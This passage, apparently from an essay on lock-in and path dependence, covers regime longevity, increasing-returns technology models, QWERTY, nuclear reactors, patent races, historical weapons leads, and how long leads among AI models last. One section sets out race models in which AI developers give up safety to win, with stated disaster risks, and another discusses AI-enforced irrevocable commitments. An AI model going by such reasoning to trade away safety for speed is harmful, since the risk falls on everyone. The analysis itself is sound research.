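- *The mortality of companies* cites evidence from Italy, Spain and France that firms' lifespans roughly fit a constant risk of death at any age.
- *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, found that in some countries the risk of failure was high at first, levelled off and then rose again with age.
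- In the computer model of *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, most later agrarian states last only about 200 years, and very large ones don't last correspondingly longer. All of the largest empires collapse from within, as their populations outgrow the supply of elite positions.

These findings weaken the case that any regime could last forever, but some of the reasons why regimes end might not apply to a government run by AI. For example, it would have no ambitious nobles if it designed its officials to be content.

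The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), thinks how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession. Such a regime has to keep up with freer countries, so it exposes its future leaders to outside influences that may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore fears technologies that solve the succession problem, as well as world government, because it would leave no outside country to compare the regime with.

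A leader who never died might do less to preserve a regime than permanently loyal soldiers and officials would. According to Kendall-Taylor in *When Dictators Die*, most changes of leadership create an opportunity to change the regime, but a dictator's death in office does not. The system the dictator built usually survives.

Hanson also doubts that one power could use AI to dominate without a very sudden jump in capability, and he thinks such a jump is unlikely. He expects that even a dominant civilisation on Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That competition might keep its dominance from lasting forever, but it would not help anyone living under a bad government before then.

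He takes the danger of world government more seriously. He writes on Overcoming Bias that a world government without outside threats could preserve itself even if it were harmful, although he also expects it to promise more than it can deliver. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, he admits that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. His disagreement with MacAskill is therefore mostly about what would cause lock-in.

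### When lock-in might be good

People sometimes deliberately make a decision hard to reverse. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen what happened when a government could abolish basic rights. AI could strengthen such protections. It could also help with the commitment problem. If AI enforced a rising state's promise of restraint and the state could not change the AI, its rivals would have less reason to attack early.

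The same technology could enforce threats. MacAskill mentions an irrevocable commitment to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation also harmed the retaliating country. Such a commitment might deter an attacker, but nobody could call off retaliation triggered by a false alarm.

Rules that seem right to their authors can also be badly wrong. The US Constitution of 1787 required the return of people who escaped from slavery. An AGI that enforced the original text would have kept returning them, but Americans abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, after a civil war. Protecting the ability to amend rules is therefore safer than making most rules permanent.

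MacAskill accepts that some lock-in may be needed to prevent a worse kind. In *What We Owe the Future*, he suggests protecting free speech and a variety of political systems, and perhaps preventing any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to restrain nations in this way could itself freeze the world's values. A treaty with an expiry date would reduce that danger if its members were still strong enough to refuse to renew it.

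## Do small early events fix the course of a technology?

Unlike a permanent constitution, which needs someone or some AI to enforce it, a technology may become locked in without anyone intending it, because each new user has good reason to follow the earlier ones. A technology has what economists call increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For example, a telephone is more useful when more people have one, and when a machine is popular, engineers learn how to improve it. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how chance can then decide which technology takes over. He described it in a working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published the best-known version as Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

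### How a small lead decides the winner

Suppose two new technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each new user is equally likely to value A at 10 and B at 8, or B at 10 and A at 8. Each person who adopts a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later users.

At first, each user picks their favourite. If A gets 20 adopters ahead by chance, its extra value of 2 exactly cancels the preference of users who like B. Once A is 21 ahead, those users choose A too, so every later user chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

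Until that point the lead is a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability. Such a walk takes an average of 21² = 441 steps to get 21 away from zero in either direction, so one technology wins after an average of 441 adopters. If one won after exactly 441, it would have 231 users and the other would have 210, so the market would look almost evenly split when the outcome became certain.

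An observer who knew everyone's preferences still couldn't predict which technology would win without knowing the order of arrival. Arthur calls the factors unknown to the observer that determine that order "historical small events."

The timing of any attempt to change the outcome also matters. When A's lead reaches 21, a payment of just over 0.1 would persuade a user who prefers B to choose B. After another 1,000 people have adopted A, the payment would have to exceed 100. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset. He admits that a government may not know which technology will turn out better, and that exploring many of them is expensive.

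The better technology can lose. Suppose the users who prefer B value A at 9 instead of 8. Before counting any benefit from other adopters, A is now worth 9.5 to the average user and B is worth 9. A needs a lead of 11 to win, while B still needs a lead of 21. Even so, A wins only 66 per cent of the time, and otherwise everyone ends up with B.

### Which assumptions produce lock-in?

The benefit from additional adopters has to outweigh people's preferences. If it stopped growing at 1.5 for each technology, it could never overcome a preference of 2, and both technologies would survive. A smaller benefit per adopter also takes much longer to outweigh preferences. If each adopter added 0.01 instead of 0.1, a technology would need a lead of 201, and the average wait would rise from 441 adopters to 40,401. Other inventions might replace both technologies before then.

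Arthur also assumes that users can't wait, that they ignore what later users will do, and that nobody owns either technology. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think these assumptions remove most of the ways markets avoid bad outcomes. Their *Path Dependence* (1998) discusses another example from Arthur's published paper. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after, although B would be worth more if more than 30 people had adopted it instead. After 100 adoptions, B would be worth 34 and A only 20.

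If a company owned B, it could pay people to adopt it early. On these figures, it would need to pay the first 20 users a total of about 63, after which B would attract users without help. The company could recover the money by charging later users, who would gain much more from B than the early ones. A's owner could also offer discounts, but would have less future value to pay for them. Users could even adopt B without a subsidy if they all expected 100 people to join and could see that B would then be better.

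This is a good reply when people know how good each technology will become, but it is weaker when the losing technology needs years of development before anyone can tell. Foresight can also strengthen the tendency towards lock-in, as Arthur finds for rational expectations about other people's choices. For example, if users disagree about which technology is better but all want the one that will win, a rumour that one of them will win can lead enough users to choose it that it does.

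### The keyboard and the quality of the evidence

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the most famous example. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, invented a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. He rearranged the keys to reduce the jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout now called QWERTY. The machine sold poorly at first. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters.

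Rival machines soon avoided the jamming problem, so they no longer needed QWERTY. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row had ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its inventors adapted it to Remington's QWERTY layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had, and employers wanted machines that most typists could use. Typists found it hard to change their habits, whereas manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was moving towards QWERTY as its standard.

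Whether this was a costly mistake depends on how much better another layout would be. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented an alternative in 1932, and David cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s which suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They traced most claims for the layout to Dvorak himself, who had also supervised the Navy study as a lieutenant commander, and they concluded that the study's design was rigged in his favour.

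In a 1956 study for the US General Services Administration, Earle Strong found no advantage for Dvorak's layout. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page on the dispute, his study had proper controls. But it had only ten people in each group, and a forum post titled *The Dvorak layout is designed to improve* mentions that some critics thought the study favoured QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis report that several other studies, using different methods, found little or no benefit from switching.

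None of these tests can rule out a small advantage for Dvorak. A large advantage is hard to believe, because a company with hundreds of typists could have retrained them and kept most of the gain. David replies that an employer has little reason to pay for a skill that workers can take to another job. That would explain why few companies paid for training, but not why so few typists learned the layout on their own. Today most computers can switch layouts in their settings, so the only real obstacle is the time it takes to learn.

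QWERTY may still be path dependent. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and simple computer searches to test stories about the layout's origins, and concluded that specific historical circumstances strongly influenced its development. Had those circumstances been different, we might now use another layout that is about as good.

### Harmless, regrettable and remediable outcomes

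In 1995, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. It is harmless if an early choice persists but no alternative would have been better. It is regrettable if another choice turns out to have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time. It is remediable if people could have known, and could have reached the better outcome at a net gain. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that harmless and regrettable cases are common. They count only remediable cases as market failures, and claim that nobody has documented one in private markets.

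Sony's Betamax video recorder fits their view, because it lost the home market to VHS despite a two-year head start. Sony's small cassette could record for only one hour, too short for a film. When Sony slowed the tape to get two hours, Matsushita did the same with its larger VHS cassette and got four. Home users quickly switched to VHS, while broadcasters, who cared more about editing than recording time, adopted the Beta format.

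In a 2009 laboratory experiment on lock-in, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This counts against the idea that markets easily get stuck, but people in a laboratory can usually find out within minutes which option pays more, while buyers of a new kind of engine may need decades to learn which design is better.

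The case for acting early on a technology depends on remediable path dependence, in which early events lead to a worse outcome that people could have avoided with what they knew at the time. Arthur's model shows why such cases are hard to find. Intervention costs least near the start, when people know least about which technology deserves support. A government can respond by supporting several technologies, but someone has to pay for the ones that fail.

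Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident that better laws and governments will replace worse ones. An inventor can get rich by selling a better product, but someone with a better constitution usually can't buy out a dictator who benefits from the present one. They think bad arrangements could last a long time where people can't make voluntary, enforceable deals. Their criticism of the keyboard story therefore does little to weaken worries about political lock-in.

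### How submarines influenced nuclear power

Nuclear reactors are a more serious example than keyboards. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow down neutrons. Cowan (1990) argues that this design dominates, although experts have considered it inferior to others, largely because the US Navy chose it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water was far ahead, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

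A submarine needs a compact reactor, while a power station on land has much more room, so the best design for one may not be the best for the other. Engineers in Canada developed reactors cooled with heavy water, and those in Britain and France built gas-cooled ones. But no rival received the same early support, so it is unfair to judge them by the reactors that were actually built, and any estimate of how good they could have become is partly guesswork.

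The Navy's decision also involved a large public programme, unlike the chance order of arrivals in Arthur's model. It shows that a government can set the direction of a civilian industry without trying to. If light water was worse for power stations, the outcome was at least regrettable. Whether it was remediable depends on what officials in the 1950s could have known and what it would have cost to develop several designs in parallel.

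### Running history more than once

A basic weakness of historical cases is that each happened only once. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by using an online music market, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were split into eight separate groups and could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Every group started with zero downloads, so the experiment produced eight histories of the same market.

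In the groups that saw download counts, the popular songs were more popular and harder to predict. One song ranked 26th out of 48 among people who could not see the counts, but came first in one group that could and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

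In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts later tested whether false popularity could last by secretly reversing the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that chance can have large effects when people copy each other. They are weaker evidence of how long the effects last. Nobody had to retrain or replace equipment to choose another song, which makes lock-in less likely than in many industries. But no company could improve its product or cut its price, which makes lock-in more likely.

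### Old river towns and bombed cities

Economists have also used geography to test whether an early advantage can outlast its cause. In *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012), Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied places in the United States where rapids blocked river traffic. Traders had to carry their goods around the rapids, a practice called portage, and towns such as Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia grew up at these points. Canals and railways later made portage unnecessary, so Bleakley and Lin could check whether people then moved away.

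They compared these sites with other places along the same rivers, and with others along the line where the rapids occur. In 2000, more than a century after most of the sites had lost their original purpose, people were still concentrated there, and the concentration showed no sign of fading. If old buildings were the only reason to stay, it should have faded as those buildings wore out. A better explanation is that people and companies still benefit from being near each other. But the study doesn't show that anyone would be better off if the towns were elsewhere, so this path dependence may be harmless.

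*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), by Donald Davis and David Weinstein, found evidence against such lasting effects in the growth of cities. It examined the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which hit 66 cities and destroyed almost half of their buildings. The cities that had shrunk most grew fastest after the war, and most cities regained their earlier place in the ranking by size within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their earlier growth paths, though Hiroshima took longer. If a city's size depended mainly on chance and past growth, the bombing should have left some cities on permanently lower growth paths.

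Japan's bombed cities may have recovered because harbours, flat land and other natural advantages determine where cities grow. If so, small early events matter less than Arthur's model suggests. Alternatively, survivors may have returned because they owned land, had relatives there and expected others to return. The bombs destroyed buildings but left the street plan and these expectations largely intact. In that case the recovery is a sign of lock-in, because it shows how hard it is to move an established city. Japan's cities were already old when they were bombed, so their recovery is better evidence about late shocks than about early ones.

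### Can policy change the direction of research?

Past research may also influence what gets researched next. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested this using car patents from about 3,400 companies and individual inventors between 1965 and 2005. They classified patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean, and those for combustion engines as dirty.

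Companies that already had many clean patents tended to produce more clean ones, and the same was true of dirty patents. Research by others in the countries where a company's inventors worked had a similar effect. These patterns could reflect lasting differences between companies, so the economists also compared how companies responded to fuel prices. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies sell in different markets, so some faced larger price rises than others. Higher fuel prices led to more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

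The direction of research therefore persisted, but it could change. In the paper's simulations, a rise in fuel prices of about 40 per cent from their 2005 level would let the stock of clean inventions overtake the dirty stock after about 15 years. Waiting makes the change more expensive because the dirty stock keeps growing. With a fuel tax, unlike a subsidy for one design, officials don't need to know whether batteries or hydrogen will work better. However, the simulations measure inventions by counting patents, and many patents never lead to a useful car.

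### Chips that favour some kinds of AI

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea in AI may win because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had developed the main methods for training them by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran slowly on the ordinary processors of the time. They became dominant after 2012, when researchers began to train them on graphics chips designed for video games. That year, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

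This example shows that hardware can delay a good idea for decades, and that the delay can end without anyone planning it. Hooker worries that it may be harder to escape next time, because chip makers now build products specifically for the calculations that current neural networks use. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described how this problem affected capsule networks, an alternative way to recognise images. Common software and chips ran the networks' main operations so inefficiently that researchers struggled to test them on a large scale.

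Switching hardware is difficult even for established methods. For *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Fraser Mince, Hooker and colleagues tried to run the functions of popular AI software on a different type of chip from the one programmers usually use. Some of the software lost more than 40 per cent of its key functions, and some of the functions that still worked became far slower. A researcher with an unusual idea may therefore have to write a lot of new software before finding out whether the idea is any good.

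This evidence shows that switching is expensive, which is only part of what Arthur's model requires. It doesn't show that a better method than today's exists and lacks only the right chip. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a company to pay for the switch if the gain were large enough, and AI companies now have enough money to design their own chips. Paying to switch works best for an idea that already looks promising in small tests. An idea that is worse at first and better only at large scale has the same problem as technology B in Arthur's second example, except that nobody can see the later payoffs in advance.

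### How easily can users change their AI model?

A company that uses an AI model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code. But the investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that only 11 per cent of the business teams it surveyed had changed provider in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same provider.

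Menlo estimated that OpenAI, the early leader, still fell from 50 per cent of business spending on models at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent by mid-2025, while Anthropic's share rose to 32 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its estimates call for some caution. In a fast-growing market, a leader can keep most of its customers and still lose share if new spending goes to its rivals.

Customers can also use several providers at once. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Andrey Fradkin studied data from OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one connection. He found that apps commonly used more than one model, and that new models gained most of their users within weeks. People who choose OpenRouter probably care more than most about being able to switch, so these results may not apply to a large bank or a government department.

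Switching AI models may become harder as companies give AI longer tasks. In a 2025 survey of 100 technology executives by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, some said they had spent so much time adjusting instructions and safeguards to one model that they hesitated to replace it. Employers in the 1890s were in a similar position, since they could easily buy a different typewriter but would have had to retrain their typists to use it.

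## How long have leads in technology races lasted?

An early lead can settle who controls a technology only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. How long a lead lasts depends partly on whether rivals keep trying to catch up. Economists studied this in the 1980s with mathematical models of patent races.

### When a small lead is enough

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two firms that want the same patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and it pays for research as long as it stays in the race. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both stayed in until the end, both would expect a loss. In the model, the firm that starts first faces no competition, even if it starts only a day earlier.

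The second firm might still win by luck, but it can never become the favourite, because the first firm gains experience just as fast. Both can foresee a day when only the first has enough experience to expect a profit despite the competition. The second firm would have to give up then, so it has no reason to spend money now.

A follower will stay in the race if it has a chance to leapfrog the leader. Leapfrogging can happen when research has several stages, since the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. It can also happen when firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, because the follower can then catch up before the leader reacts.

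For example, suppose a patent is worth 100, and in each period a firm can advance one step for 5 or two steps for 12. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss decides a tie. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, so the follower can at best tie, by taking two steps while the leader takes one. The leader takes two steps 76 per cent of the time, and the follower gives up 86 per cent of the time. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up. As the delay in information shrinks towards zero, a follower even slightly behind gives up too.

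In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty about the research. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows.

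These models probably overstate how safe a lead in AI is, because they assume a single prize. Several AI companies can earn money from similar products, and a government that fears a rival's dominance may pay for a project that will never make a profit. Such companies and governments have good reasons to continue even when they are well behind.

### How rivalry affects caution

A team can also try to win by being less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity. At 0 they don't care who wins, and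 at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both teams know everything. With five teams, the three figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

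Knowledge is dangerous here because the leader can work out from the second team's position how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead lets it be more careful. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while one that is a full point ahead takes no risk.

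Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception in which public information lowers the risk. When the maximum capability and the enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 67 per cent risk if their capabilities are public and a 78 per cent risk if each knows only its own.

An earlier model assumed that the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore added a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)). With a lead of 0.5, its chance of winning is 73 per cent if *m* is 2 and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 20.

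This largely reverses the result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may cut back on safety if they find they are close, but may feel less pressure to do so if they find they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is a new version of an existing one. Openness would therefore be riskier if better AI comes mainly from improving today's systems than if it needs an unexpected idea.

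A large lead may not make everyone safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled a race and found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work led by Stafford found that a larger gap raises the risk when rivals are very hostile. Nobody has measured hostility or decisiveness in a real race, so the models are better at showing what the danger depends on than how large it is.

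### Battleships, bombs and missiles

HMS *Dreadnought*, with ten large guns and steam turbines, outclassed every other battleship when it joined the British fleet in December 1906. Germany's first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, less than three years later. The American and Japanese navies had also been planning battleships with only big guns, so Britain would not have had the idea to itself for long. *Dreadnought* also made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of those than Germany did.

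Yet Germany never caught up in numbers. In 1909, after a false alarm that Germany was secretly building faster, Britain committed to eight large warships in one year. By a common count, it had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers when war broke out in 1914, and Germany had 17. Britain lost its lead in design within three years, but it stayed ahead in numbers because it had more shipyards and didn't have to pay for an army as large as Germany's.

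The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, though Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and find uranium. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

For most of these years the United States had few bombs to use in any attempt to dominate the world. It had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but did not expect the attack alone to force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet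 Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing roughly ten times as many people.

The American monopoly ended just as the arsenal was becoming large. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps 120, but by then an American attack could have led to nuclear retaliation against Europe. If the Soviet Union had built its first bomb as late as the CIA predicted, American leaders would have had several years with hundreds of bombs and no nuclear opponent. They might still not have attacked, since Truman rejected preventive war. The case is weak evidence that a monopoly can't bring dominance, because this one was too short and the United States was too reluctant to exploit it.

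In the "missile gap", the United States raced to overcome a Soviet lead that didn't exist. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy promised in the 1960 election campaign to close the gap. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped to reduce the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number may have been four. The United States was already ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built enough missiles to catch up around the end of the 1960s.

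Fear of a German bomb had also started the American nuclear programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In both races, better information would probably have reduced the pressure to hurry, as it does in their model when rivals are far apart. But the Minuteman programme also had strong supporters in the air force and Congress, so the truth about Soviet missiles came too late to stop it.

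### Why inventors often lose their advantage

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a country needs both money and the ability to reorganise its armed forces to adopt a military innovation. Rich rivals can soon copy an innovation that mainly takes money, but one that also requires new kinds of units, training and careers spreads more slowly, so the first user's advantage lasts longer. But the inventor may be bad at reorganising. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, yet by 1941 Japan and the United States had the strongest carrier fleets. They had learned to use large groups of aircraft as a main striking force.

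Horowitz argued in 2018 that military AI would spread quickly if it grew out of commercial technology, and more slowly if only armed forces had a use for it. Since the leading AI models are commercial products, this suggests that leads in the software will be short. But an army that learns to reorganise around AI could keep its advantage for longer.

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of economic power mainly through how widely each country adopts them. Before the First World War, German companies dominated the world market for synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by the training of many ordinary engineers. Japan later led in memory chips and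 consumer electronics, but it did not overtake the United States, which adopted computers more widely.

If Ding is right, a country could have the best AI model for years and gain little from it. But his cases unfolded over decades, as people learned to use each new technology. AI that could train workers or do their jobs might shorten that process. A country also wouldn't need to adopt AI widely to use it in a cyberattack.

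Historians choose most of these cases after they know how the race ended, and often because the ending was dramatic. Races that a follower quietly abandoned leave fewer records, so the famous cases may make leads look shorter than they usually are. The length of a lead also depends on what counts as its end. The American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years if it ended with the first Soviet test, but more than three decades if it ended when the Soviet stockpile grew as large as the American one, around 1978.

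### How often has the best AI model changed?

The record for AI is more complete, because analysts can compare every major public model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI found that no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months.

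These figures exaggerate how often companies lose the lead, because a company can replace its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1 came after o1-mini, and its o3-pro came after o3. Some changes in the lead are also too small to be certain. When o3 passed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, the difference was about 2.4 points, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlapped.

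Countries have changed places much less often than companies. Every model that set a record on the index between the start of 2023 and December 2025 came from the United States. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model and measured how much earlier an American model had reached the same level. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The United States therefore kept first place for years, even though an American company could lose it within weeks.

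The measurements from 2026 disagree about whether the gap is growing:

- CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.
- Models whose weights anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, up from three in an earlier analysis, as Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, reported in May.
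- In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed another Chinese model significantly below the newest leading models at hacking tasks.
- In October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. This comes from The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).
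- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap might grow to as much as nine months.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A gap of 3 per cent on a test doesn't show how long the follower needs to close it, and two models can answer puzzles equally well but differ greatly at hacking. Even a single index can yield two lengths for the same gap. Edwards and Emberson's four-month gap was equal to eight points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at Epoch AI's average pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress comes in jumps, so the gap in months depends on when the last jump happened.

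### Chips and unreleased models

Comparing models also leaves out how many copies each side can run. If two countries had equally good software but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run far more AI researchers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China for this reason. Bloomberg's analyst thinks China's progress casts doubt on the policy, because Chinese researchers have learned to get more out of Chinese chips. Ahmed lists the controls as one cause of a widening gap, along with a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Both could be right if clever engineering made up for scarce chips until recently but can't keep doing so.

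Public rankings also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so release dates would place the company's progress almost four months too late. If rivals held their models back for the same length of time, the gap between them would still look about right. But a company that kept its best model for its own research could build a large lead that no public ranking would show.

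These uncertainties matter to the case for acting early because some AI developers want to use a lead to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing makes people overreact to signs of Chinese strength, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. The missile gap is a precedent for such fear, though officials in 1960 knew much less about their rival than anyone can now learn by testing a public model.

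### Would leads still shrink if AI research sped up?

AI progress has already sped up once without leaving followers further behind, because the new method spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, and about three points below o1.

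That acceleration was modest and public. DeepSeek knew that reasoning models worked because OpenAI was selling one. A company that automated its research might keep its methods and the resulting models secret for at least a few months. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may already be growing because American companies use AI to develop their next models.

Followers could still use their own AI researchers to copy what worked. If openly available models stay about four months behind, followers may also be able to automate their research soon after the leader does. But a four-month lead would matter much more once the leader's research had sped up. A follower with fewer chips could also run fewer AI researchers to help it catch up.

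Past leads in weapons eroded over years, while the leader was still building ships or bombs. A lead in AI software could shrink faster because a rival can copy a file overnight, or become decisive sooner because the leader can deploy a new model immediately. The record since 2023 suggests that a lead is more likely to shrink faster, as long as companies keep releasing their best models soon after building them.

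## When is it rational to act before the evidence is in?

If a government can't tell whether a lead in AI will shrink or become decisive, the case for waiting depends on what it would learn in the meantime and what it could still do afterwards. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, first for projects that destroy wild land, then for climate change, and in the last few years for AI.

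### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why it can be better to wait before starting an irreversible project, as in the earlier example of the dam. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

Suppose a new technology is safe with probability 0.9, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.1, it causes a permanent loss of 100. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. If society waits one period to learn whether the technology is safe, and deploys it only if it is, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

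The technology passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because 8 is better than nothing, but waiting is better still. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the option to wait, and they argue that it should count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost.

Waiting is only slightly better here, and modest changes to the numbers reverse the answer. If the benefit were 12 per period, deploying now would be worth 11.6 and waiting 10.8. Deploying now would also be better if society could repair enough of the damage to keep the loss below 90. Waiting is better only if people learn a lot in the meantime. With a test that missed one harmful technology in ten, waiting would be worth only 8, the same as deploying now.

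### When waiting closes the option

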